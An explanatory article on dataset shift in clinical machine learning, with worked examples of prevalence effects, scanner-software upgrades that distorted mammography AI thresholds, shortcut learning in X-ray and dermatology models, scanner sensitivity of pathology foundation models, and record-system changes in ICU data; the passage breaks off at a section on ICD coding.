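# Dataset shift in clinical machine learning, and stress tests that locate where models fail

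## What dataset shift is and why an average score can hide it

Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in the data used to build a model and the joint distribution where the model is used. In medicine, the inputs may be an X-ray, a set of blood results or a page of notes, and the outcome may be a diagnosis or an event such as death in hospital. A machine-learning model is a formula whose numbers a computer has fitted to past cases. Fitting does not guarantee that the model will work on patients, equipment or clinical practices that were missing from those cases. Developers usually check a model on an in-distribution test set, meaning held-out data from the same source as the training data, and report one average score.

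A model can score higher on new data from the hospitals it was trained on than on data from elsewhere. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. On new X-rays from both hospitals combined, it reached an AUC of 0.931. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, the AUC was 0.815. It was also lower on each training hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH, so the pooled score was higher than the score for any single source.

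The explanation is that pneumonia was much more common in the X-rays from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%). The AUC is calculated from pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. Given those rates and the sizes of the two collections, about 73% of pairs consist of a Mount Sinai X-ray with pneumonia and an NIH X-ray without it. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gets all of those pairs right, and Zech and colleagues measured its AUC at 0.861. A network can apply something like this rule because the source is detectable in the image. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both institutions.

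They then built training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each of the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the score rose on the pooled test set but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network was using the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, though the team could not rule out other differences between the sites as the cause. Networks trained on data from a single hospital showed no significant drop in Indiana, but the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a sizeable drop.

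Drops in accuracy on external data are common. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, which found that 81% had such a drop and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC.

### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

Write x for everything the model receives about a patient and y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(x,y) states how often each combination of the two occurs, and it splits into factors in two ways:

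P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

The first version multiplies the mix of patients, P(x), by the risk for each kind of patient, P(y|x). The second multiplies how common the outcome is, P(y), by what patients with and without it look like, P(x|y). Each standard type of shift is a change in one factor.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. The true risk for a 75-year-old with given findings is the same in both populations, but the model may estimate it poorly because its training data included few 75-year-olds.

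**Prevalence shift**, also called label shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease might be twice as common in one hospital as in another but cause the same symptoms in both.

**Concept shift** is a change in P(y|x), so the same inputs now carry a different risk. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), which covers models that predict whether cancer will recur, gives two ways this can happen between hospitals. Standards of care may differ, or the patients may differ in something nobody recorded, such as a genetic alteration in the tumour. In the second case, the biology is the same everywhere, and the shift arises entirely because x omits the variable that differs.

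A fourth possibility is a change in P(x|y) with P(y) constant. Butler and colleagues illustrate it with imaging equipment that renders the same disease differently. This is one form of acquisition shift, a change in how the data are produced. Even a software upgrade on a mammography machine can cause it. Some work on imaging classifies scanner changes as covariate shift instead. That is valid only if a given image still implies the same risk after the change, which is often not the case.

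The types also overlap mathematically. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, makes this plain:

odds of disease given x = [P(x|disease) / P(x|no disease)] × odds of disease before seeing x

If the disease becomes rarer, the last term falls, and so does the risk for every x. A prevalence shift therefore changes P(y|x) as well. It has its own name because the new prevalence alone accounts for the whole change.

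Butler and colleagues consider mixtures of these types of shift more common than not in healthcare. The University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed both who was in the hospital (P(x)) and what a fever implied about bacterial sepsis (P(y|x)). A change in how diagnoses are coded can also cause both kinds of shift. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) found covariate and concept shift together in one Boston hospital's records from 2008 to 2019, around the move from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes. Models that predicted death in hospital did worse across that change.

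Correctly identifying the type of shift can still leave its cause unknown. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the distribution of inputs is visibly different. The investigators treat this as covariate shift and apply importance weighting, which retrains the model with extra weight on the old patients who most resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because the second hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient, and those readings need to be calibrated. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) show in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* that the wrong correction can also do harm, since one designed for prevalence shift can distort a model's predicted risks when the shift is of another type.

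### The basic measures, and what prevalence does to them

Most clinical models output a score or a risk. To turn that into an action, a hospital picks a decision threshold, the score above which it flags a patient. Four rates then describe the result:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model leaves alone.
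- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is calculated without choosing a threshold. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the condition.

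Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients. The clinics differ only in prevalence.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 2% |
| Patients with the condition, flagged | 90 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Patients without it, flagged | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| Positive predictive value | 90/180 = 50% | 18/116 = 15.5% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.8% | 99.8% |
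| Share of all patients classified correctly | 90% | 90% |

Half of the alarms at clinic A are real, compared with fewer than one in six at clinic B, where a doctor would have good reason to start ignoring them. Yet sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy are the same at both clinics, and so is the AUC, because a pure prevalence shift doesn't change how scores are distributed among sick patients or among healthy ones. A report with only these figures would show no difference between the clinics.

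The change does affect calibration. If the model correctly assigned a 50% risk to a group of patients at clinic A, the true risk for patients with the same input data at clinic B is 15.5%. When only prevalence has changed, multiplying the predicted odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old (here 2/98 divided by 10/90, or about 0.18) corrects the predictions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that studies report calibration less often than measures of ranking such as the AUC, although poor calibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment.

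The same arithmetic applies to a real deployment. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* describes a system whose F1 score fell from 0.831 in development to 0.653 at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, so it changes with prevalence, and 48.4% of the training X-rays were abnormal, compared with 27.9% at the hospital. If the development test had the same mix as the training set, and sensitivity and specificity were equal, both would be about 84%, and the change in mix alone would lower F1 to about 0.74. Under these rough assumptions, about half of the fall could occur without any deterioration in the model. The rest could have several causes. The training data came from two types of X-ray equipment and the hospital used one, the hospital's radiologists had clinical information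 beyond the image, and many of the missed cases were rib and collarbone fractures, which made up less than 0.5% of the training examples.

### Why the direction of cause matters

Which shifts are likely for a given model depends largely on whether its inputs are causes or effects of the outcome. Smoking helps cause lung cancer, while a shadow on a scan is an effect of it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call prediction from cause to effect "causal" and prediction from effect to cause "anticausal".

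The distinction between covariate shift and prevalence shift is useful because a cause and the mechanism by which it acts tend to vary independently. For a model that predicts disease from risk factors, covariate shift is the natural expectation. One town can have more smokers than another without tobacco being any more harmful there, so P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For a model that detects disease in images, the disease can become more common without looking any different. P(y) then changes while P(x|y) stays the same, which is prevalence shift. Many models built on hospital records use both risk factors and symptoms as inputs, so both kinds of shift can affect them.

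An image can also be the cause of its label. To tell which case applies, Castro and colleagues propose asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A skin lesion's biopsy result would have been the same, so predicting it from the image is an anticausal task. But if the label is a dermatologist's visual verdict of "benign" or "suspicious", editing the image would have changed it, so the image causes the label. The same is true of the outlines that radiologists draw around brain tumours. A model trained on such labels reproduces the annotators' habits, and concept shift can occur simply because annotators at another hospital follow different grading rules or have less experience. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image.

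The direction also affects how a shift can be handled. According to Castro and colleagues, covariate shift in a causal task does little harm if the model is flexible enough and the training data cover the new range of patients. Prevalence shift can be corrected if the new prevalence is known. A change in labelling rules may require fresh labels, and a change in how the disease shows itself in the body has no general remedy. Acquisition shift can occur in tasks of either direction.

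### Why models with equal scores can differ

Two models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways. The mismatch between datasets described so far can't explain this, because it is the same for both models. The reason is underspecification, which means that models with equal test scores behave differently on shifted data.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use a simple epidemic model to show how models that fit the same data equally well can make very different predictions. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. The early data determine only this difference, so many pairs of β and D fit equally well, and some predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. The computer returns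 a different pair depending on where its search starts.

Large neural networks have millions of such loose parameters. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers that set the starting point for the last stage of training. The copies had similar AUCs on the standard test set, but their AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The smaller sample doesn't readily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had almost the same calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

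The team found a similar result with hospital records. They trained fifteen networks to predict acute kidney injury, all with nearly the same test score, then altered the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by amounts that varied between networks. After these changes, two networks that differed only in their random starting point reversed their decisions mostly for different patients and times.

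An in-distribution test set cannot distinguish such models because they perform equally well on it. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, make the same criticism of cross-validation, which repeatedly splits data into training and test sets but always draws both from one source. A stress test, which evaluates models on inputs or patient groups deliberately changed in a known way, can distinguish them. The result applies only to the trained model that was tested, so a model retrained with the same code and data needs its own test.

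### Where shifts come from, and how much is too much

Past failures suggest what a stress test should change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) sorts the common causes of failure into three groups, and its supplement provides the studies behind each.

Changes in **technology** include new scanners, laboratory tests, coding systems and record software. One model for hip fractures depended heavily on the scanner's make and model, and did much worse when researchers compared patients matched on such details.

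Changes in **population and setting** include new demographics, kinds of clinic, treatments and diseases. A model that forecast the course of rheumatoid arthritis had an AUC of 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital.

Changes in **behaviour** are the easiest to overlook because they can happen while the machines and patients stay the same. Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious lesion with ink, and the specificity of one commercial melanoma detector differed by up to 40% depending on the marking. Payment rules alter which diagnoses hospitals record. The model can also change its users' behaviour when they come to rely on it too much.

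These groups describe where a shift starts, and any of them can produce any of the mathematical types. They do not describe how large the shift is, which matters because a slightly noisier scanner may be harmless while a much noisier one may be dangerous. The performance floor is the lowest value of a named metric accepted for a stated clinical use. The failure threshold is the smallest shift, or the smallest severity in a stress test, at which performance falls below that floor. Severity is the measured size of the change applied in the test. The failure threshold differs from the decision threshold, the score a hospital chooses for flagging patients.

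## When scanners, protocols and image software change

Acquisition shift can change the image files a model receives even when the patients, the disease and the model stay the same. Many steps lie between a patient and the image file, and a change at any of them can alter the model's scores.

For a mammogram, a radiographer compresses the breast under a paddle, and the machine sets the X-ray voltage and exposure, usually automatically. The detector records a raw image, which manufacturers label "for processing". Software in the machine then adjusts contrast, sharpness and noise to make the "for presentation" image that radiologists read. An AI product may process the file again before analysing it. Transpara, a commercial mammography system, first normalises image intensity to remove differences between manufacturers, according to *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate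 in mammography screening?* This can remove an overall change in brightness, but not necessarily a change in how sharply the machine renders a tiny calcification. In pathology, laboratory staff fix, slice and stain the tissue before it is scanned. Slide scanners then differ in colour response, resolution, compression and post-processing.

### Why scores can all rise together

An image network first turns the picture into a long list of numbers, its features (also called an embedding). In a typical classifier, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

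log-odds of disease = w·f + b

Here f is the list of features, w the weights and b a constant. Suppose new image software adds the same list of numbers, d, to every patient's features. The log-odds become w·f + b + w·d. The extra term w·d is the same for everyone, so all the scores move in the same direction and the order of the patients doesn't change. But a fixed decision threshold now falls at a different place in that order.

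In a made-up example, the model's log-odds for healthy women follow a bell curve, and those for women with cancer follow an equally wide curve 2.33 standard deviations higher, which gives an AUC of 0.95. A threshold 1.2 standard deviations above the healthy average flags 11.5% of healthy women. If new software raises every score by 0.7 standard deviations, the same threshold flags 31% of healthy women and catches 97% of cancers instead of 87%, as if the hospital had lowered its threshold by 0.7 standard deviations. The AUC on the new images is still 0.95, and it falls only to 0.94 if an evaluator pools equal numbers of old and new images.

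Real shifts come close to this pattern in some data. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) compared the features of tissue images from different scanners and found clouds of points with much the same shape, shifted by a nearly constant amount. But it also concludes that correcting the shift requires retraining deep layers of the network, which would be unnecessary if the shift were a pure offset.

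### A software upgrade in Scotland

Breast screening in north-east Scotland provides the clearest measured case. Researchers there ran Mia, a commercial AI product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 past screens from April 2016 to March 2019. The women were aged about 50 to 70, and screening had found cancer in 450 of them. All five mammography machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from machines made by Hologic and three other manufacturers, but no one had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions before.

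Mia's AUC was 0.95, but at the vendor's preset threshold of 0.1117 it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. At that threshold, sensitivity was 97.3% and specificity was 52.7%.

The researchers gave the vendor 16,204 screens for setting a local threshold, and it chose 0.2938. This exposed a second problem, a jump in Mia's recall rate on four of the machines, at a different date on each. The image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed, but its monthly recall rate was 8.3–13.2% before the upgrade and 23.8–38.6% after it. The first human reader's monthly recall rate was 3.8–6.9% before and 2.5–7.9% after.

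This is strong evidence that the upgrade was responsible. A seasonal change or a new mix of patients is unlikely to have coincided with each machine's upgrade date, and the human readers' sensitivity and specificity stayed steady. It is less clear which part of the upgrade mattered, because version 1.8 included several enhancements that could affect the image.

The AUC of 0.95 pools both software versions. Only 66 of the 450 cancers and 10,190 of the 55,466 cancer-free screens came after the upgrade, so about 72% of the pairs used to compute that AUC compare two images from the same version. As in the made-up example, a pooled AUC can stay high even when scores jump sharply. It also does not show how well Mia ranked women on version 1.8 alone.

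The vendor corrected for the change by setting separate thresholds of 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. If these are read as probabilities, they correspond to odds of 0.37 and 0.76, so the odds for a borderline woman had roughly doubled. On the 45,444 screens the vendor had not used to set thresholds, the recall rate fell to 13.0%, with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 87.6%.

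Mia still did not perform well enough to work alone. The first human reader recalled 5.4% of the same women, and the acceptable rate in the UK is below 9%, although that limit applies to two readers with arbitration. Mia would have found more of the 303 cancers that screening detected (277, against 261 for the first reader), but only 4.7% of the women it recalled had one of these cancers, compared with 10.7% for the reader. Specificity still differed between machines. There were so few cancers after the upgrade that the vendor needed 35 extra cases from one machine to set the second threshold. Any hospital that upgrades its equipment would face the same shortage, because no cancers have yet been confirmed on images from the new software version.

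### Other machines, and scores that fall

Google's mammography system had a similar problem with the same Hologic model. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 115,973 women from five English screening services. The system recalled 6.3% of women imaged on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those imaged on the Selenia Dimensions.

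The team then ran the system silently at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024, using thresholds based on older images. In the first weeks it recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After the team raised the thresholds, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as in the earlier data. As in Scotland, the system ranked cases as well as before, but its original thresholds no longer worked. Equipment was only one of several possible causes here, because human readers had become more specific since 2016 and the case mix had changed.

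Scores can also fall. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran the commercial product ProFound AI, which scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The team chose thresholds that maximised sensitivity plus specificity, first for all machines together and then for each machine.

| | Siemens Inspiration | GE Pristina | Philips L50 |
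|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Women flagged at a shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed at 23 | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Women flagged at own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed at own threshold | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 |

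The gap remained after adjusting for age, breast density and other recorded differences. A fall like this is more dangerous than a rise, because a surge of false alarms prompts people to investigate, while a drop in alarms can be mistaken for good performance.

Separate thresholds helped less on the Philips machine than in Scotland. They raised sensitivity on the Philips images from 65.7% to 77.1%, including cancers that appeared within a year of a clear screen, while radiologists without AI had reached 94.3%. This suggests that the machine's images had weakened the AI's ranking of cases as well as lowering its scores. However, the sensitivity figures are based on only 35 cancers, and the 95% interval for the 77.1% runs from 60% to 90%. The team also tested the thresholds on the same data used to set them, which inflates the result. Blum and colleagues suspect that the product was trained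 on too few Philips images, but they also mention differences between raw and processed images as a possible cause.

### Exposure, compression and the limits of observation

Settings also vary between patients on a single machine. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) covers seven parameters: machine version, X-ray voltage, exposure delivered, relative exposure, paddle size, compression force and breast thickness. William Lotter's team analysed 28,278 mammograms from 22,626 women; 324 of the mammograms preceded a cancer diagnosis within a year. They tested the 11 best models from the DREAM Challenge, a public competition, and an ensemble that combines them. Adjusting for several clinical factors, they estimated how each parameter was associated with the sensitivity and specificity of the models and of the radiologists' original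 readings.

The associations between acquisition settings and accuracy reached 10 percentage points for sensitivity and 5 for specificity, and some differed between AI and radiologists. Each one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 4.5-point drop in the AI ensemble's specificity, or 45 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, but with no significant change for radiologists. Greater compression force was associated with a 1.3-point drop in specificity for radiologists and no significant change for the AI. Higher voltage was associated with slightly better specificity for both, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*. A radiologist's impression that an image looks fine is therefore weak evidence that a model will read it accurately.

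Lowering the exposure might not raise the AI's specificity, because machines deliver more radiation to thick or dense breasts, which may be harder to interpret at any exposure. Adjustment can correct for this only as far as the records describe the breast accurately. The effect of machine version is also hard to isolate, because newer machines were used in later years and perhaps at different clinics. Exposure may still affect radiologists, even though the result for them was not statistically significant.

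*Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* (2026) imaged a breast phantom, an artificial object that imitates breast tissue, at different exposure settings and passed the images to an AI system. Because the phantom replaces patients, who differ from one another, any systematic change in score must come from the settings. However, one phantom cannot represent the variety of real breasts or show how the settings affect sensitivity.

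### Models that learn the scanner instead of the disease

In the mammography cases, the model mostly still recognised cancer, but the equipment distorted its scores. A model can also use the equipment as a clue to the diagnosis, even within one health system, much as the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues apparently used the hospital.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) trained and tested networks on 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 3% of which showed a fracture. From the image alone, the networks detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78, identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, and predicted whether a doctor had ordered the scan as a priority with an AUC of 0.79.

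To find out what the fracture model relied on, the team built test sets in which each fracture X-ray had a fracture-free partner from a similar patient. Matching on age and sex barely changed the AUC (0.76). Adding body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. When the pairs also matched on scanner, department, order priority and other details of the hospital process, the AUC was 0.52 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58), so the model did no better than guessing. Hospitals send patients with different complaints to different departments, and departments have their own scanners, so the scanner helps predict who has a fracture even though it doesn't cause fractures.

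Resetting the threshold would not fix such a model, because if the hospital moved its scanners around, the model would rank patients incorrectly. Even before anything changes, a doctor who combines the model's score with the knowledge that a patient has just fallen may be counting the fall twice. When the team imitated this by treating the two as independent evidence, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap.

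The simple design of Badgeley and colleagues' model probably made the problem worse. They shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and compressed the resulting 2,048 features into ten numbers that captured the largest differences between images. The model of scanner used was the best predictor of eight of those ten. The shrinking and compression could easily have removed the signs of a fine crack in a bone, and only 572 of the training images showed a fracture.

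A more carefully built hip-fracture model, developed by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, passed a similar test. When Badgeley and colleagues reanalysed its results, its AUC was 0.99 on both random and matched patients. It had about twice as many training images, with a higher share of fractures, and it cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at high resolution. The test was easier to pass in Adelaide because fewer variables were available for matching. Still, the result shows that dependence on the scanner is avoidable.

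### Ink on the skin

Clinicians can also add misleading clues, such as ink marks around suspicious moles. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe on images of 130 moles and melanomas, each photographed with and without violet marks. Because each lesion was compared with itself, differences between patients cannot explain any change in the network's output.

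The network's specificity fell from 84.1% without ink to 45.8% with ink, which means 41 more false alarms among the 107 benign moles. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. Most scores rose, much as in the mammography cases, and sensitivity went up from 95.7% to 100%. This is probably because melanomas in the training images had ink around them more often than benign moles did.

Cropping the marked images to the lesion raised specificity to 97.2%, well above that for the unmarked originals. Removing the ink cannot explain the whole difference, so the tighter framing must have helped too. In a follow-up, Winkler, Sies and Fink tested the scale bars that some cameras overlay on images. Four kinds of bar reduced specificity, to between 0% and 43.9%. Two of them also lowered the AUC, in the worst case to 0.520, which is close to chance. An addition that a dermatologist would ignore can therefore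 make the model's ranking of lesions unreliable, as well as its classification threshold.

### Do foundation models resist scanner differences?

Older pathology networks could be very sensitive to the scanner. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, trained detectors to find dividing cells in breast tumours. The average F1 score was 0.683 when the training images came from the same scanner as the test images, and 0.325 when they came from one other scanner.

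Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, usually without diagnostic labels. They typically keep its weights fixed and train a small classifier on its features. Training on a wider range of images might make the features less dependent on the scanner.

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on each of five devices, so that only the scanner differed. They compared 13 pathology foundation models and one older network, using classifiers trained on a separate American collection to predict tumour grade and three routine biomarkers. The AUC mostly stayed similar across scanners, but calibration did not, so the same predicted risk could correspond to different actual risks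 on different devices. No model was reliably robust, and none of model size, recency or amount of training data explained the differences between models. Models trained on images paired with text seemed more stable, but they were not among the most accurate.

Other groups have found the same weakness. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, reported that predictions for the same tissue varied by scanner with all five foundation models they tried. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced a measure called the robustness index. For each image patch, it looks at the patches with the most similar features. It counts those of the same tissue class from a different medical centre (SO) and those of a different class from the same centre (OS):

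robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

A value near 1 means the features group patches by biology, and a value below 0.5 means they group patches more by medical centre. The index reflects differences in staining and other local practices as well as scanners. The journal version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), reports robustness deficits in all 20 models tested.

Some evidence is more favourable to foundation models. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports "encouraging robustness" in three that classified soft-tissue tumours, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. Asif and Minhas (2026) found that twelve pathology foundation models withstood artificial image perturbations better than older networks, although increasing model size brought diminishing returns. These findings are consistent with the Stockholm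 results if foundation models are more robust than older networks but still not stable enough to use the same threshold on every scanner.

Further training can reduce the problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used a public set of tissue sections prepared with 13 stains and scanned on seven scanners. The training rewards a model for picking out the same spot of tissue in an image made with another stain or scanner. All the candidate spots in that image share one stain and scanner, so recognising the scanner gives no advantage. The robustness index rose in all seven models tested, from 0.470 to 0.836 in the weakest and from 0.861 to 0.909 in the strongest. The developers used this index to decide which version of each model to keep, so the gains may be slightly overstated, but matching also improved on scanners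 and stains left out of training. Calibration, which also suffered in Stockholm, got worse on general benchmarks for several models.

Similar experiments are harder in radiology because, unlike rescanning a glass slide, each repeat mammogram exposes the patient to more radiation. Most studies therefore compare different patients at different hospitals, and their results mix scanner effects with differences in population and labelling. *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (2025) found that F1 scores for diagnosis fell by up to 50% on outside datasets. Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, tested 15 models on 12 outside datasets, and even the best performed unevenly across them.

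The features of radiology models contain information about the scanner. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier used such features to identify the manufacturer of a chest X-ray machine, out of 15, with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common one. For CT, *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) notes that the scans a model treats as most similar may share a scanner or protocol rather than a disease.

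A diagnostic model may not use scanner information even when a classifier can identify the scanner from the features. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested for this reliance on images of blood cells by deleting the three directions in feature space that best separated the scanners, then retraining the diagnostic classifier. Performance on other scanners improved by 0.126 to 0.145 for three general-purpose image models, so their classifiers had been relying partly on the scanner. For DinoBloom, a model made for blood cells, the gain was only 0.01 to 0.05, although it too had failed on one of the outside datasets. Removing an average scanner difference could not fix most of its errors.

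## When records, definitions and clinical practice change over time

A hospital record shows what staff did for a patient as well as how ill the patient was. A blood count appears only if a doctor ordered one, and the date beside a diagnosis of diabetes is the day a doctor entered it, perhaps years after the disease began. Money also affects what staff write down. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) cites a study in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses. New software, codes, laboratory methods or payment rules can therefore change a model's data even if the patients stay the same.

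Sicker patients also have more data in their records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) reports on the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients whose illness was a constant threat to life had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients did. A developer who keeps only patients with enough data will build the model on a sicker group than the hospital treats.

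### What the timing of a test gives away

Agniel and colleagues measured how much of a laboratory test's predictive value comes from the result and how much from the circumstances of the order. They used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals in 2005–2006. For each of 272 common tests, they predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. Every model included age, sex and race, plus the test result, the timing of the order (hour, weekday and gap since the last such test), or both.

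The white blood cell count, which rises in many infections, shows why the timing of a test matters. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived for three years. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their count was abnormal, with 93.0% surviving if it was low and 91.4% if it was high. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless a patient is already ill. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the pattern.

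The presence of an order, regardless of the test's result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Survival was usually worse when a test had been ordered, but it was better for 22 tests, including cholesterol and others typical of routine check-ups. In models built from two consecutive tests of the same type, results or timing improved the prediction of survival for 174 types of test, and timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of these.

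Each of these models used only one type of test, so timing might add much less to a model with hundreds of inputs. Still, the finding suggests a weakness in models that rely on timing, because an hour of the day has no fixed medical meaning. If a hospital changed its staff rota and moved the routine ward blood draw from 6 am to 4 am, the change would cause a concept shift, because many ordinary inpatients would then have 4 am results and the risk associated with that hour would fall.

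### A new record system

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston switched the record software in its intensive care units from Philips CareVue to MetaVision. The new system used different codes for the same measurements, so heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

Many researchers build models on MIMIC-III, a public database from these units. Its curators shift each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy, so researchers usually mix all the years in their training and test sets. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the true years for 21,877 stays. They used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would exceed three days. In the set-up most favourable to the models, they retrained them every year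 on all earlier data and tested them on the next year.

When models used the raw item codes, their AUC for predicting death fell sharply after the switch. The largest drop from the first test year was 0.29 for a random forest (which averages many decision trees), 0.22 and 0.18 for two neural networks designed for time series, and 0.13 for logistic regression.

The reason has to do with record-keeping. For a patient recorded in MetaVision, every old column is empty. The new columns contain values, but they were empty throughout the training data, so the models could not have learned how to use them. The inputs also included a marker for whether staff had measured each item in a given hour, so the new patient's data looked like those of someone nobody was monitoring. Most of the models did not recover quickly even with yearly retraining. One neural network with a built-in way of handling missing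 values began to recover after about two years of new data.

Nestor and colleagues largely solved the problem by manually grouping the 181 measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes fed the same input. The largest drop shrank to 0.06 for the random forest and 0.01 for logistic regression, though one neural network still lost 0.13. For predictions of long stays, the random forest's largest drop shrank from 0.10 to 0.03. Automatically grouping items by the wording of their descriptions helped only some models. The manual grouping is specific to this database, so a hospital with different software would have to make its own.

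Mixing the years, as is usual, would have hidden most of this. On randomly mixed data, the random forest with raw codes had an AUC of 0.82, because its training set included patients from both systems. When the team tested it only on later years, its AUC averaged 0.76 and varied widely from year to year. With the grouped inputs, the two figures were almost the same (0.86 and 0.85).

### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

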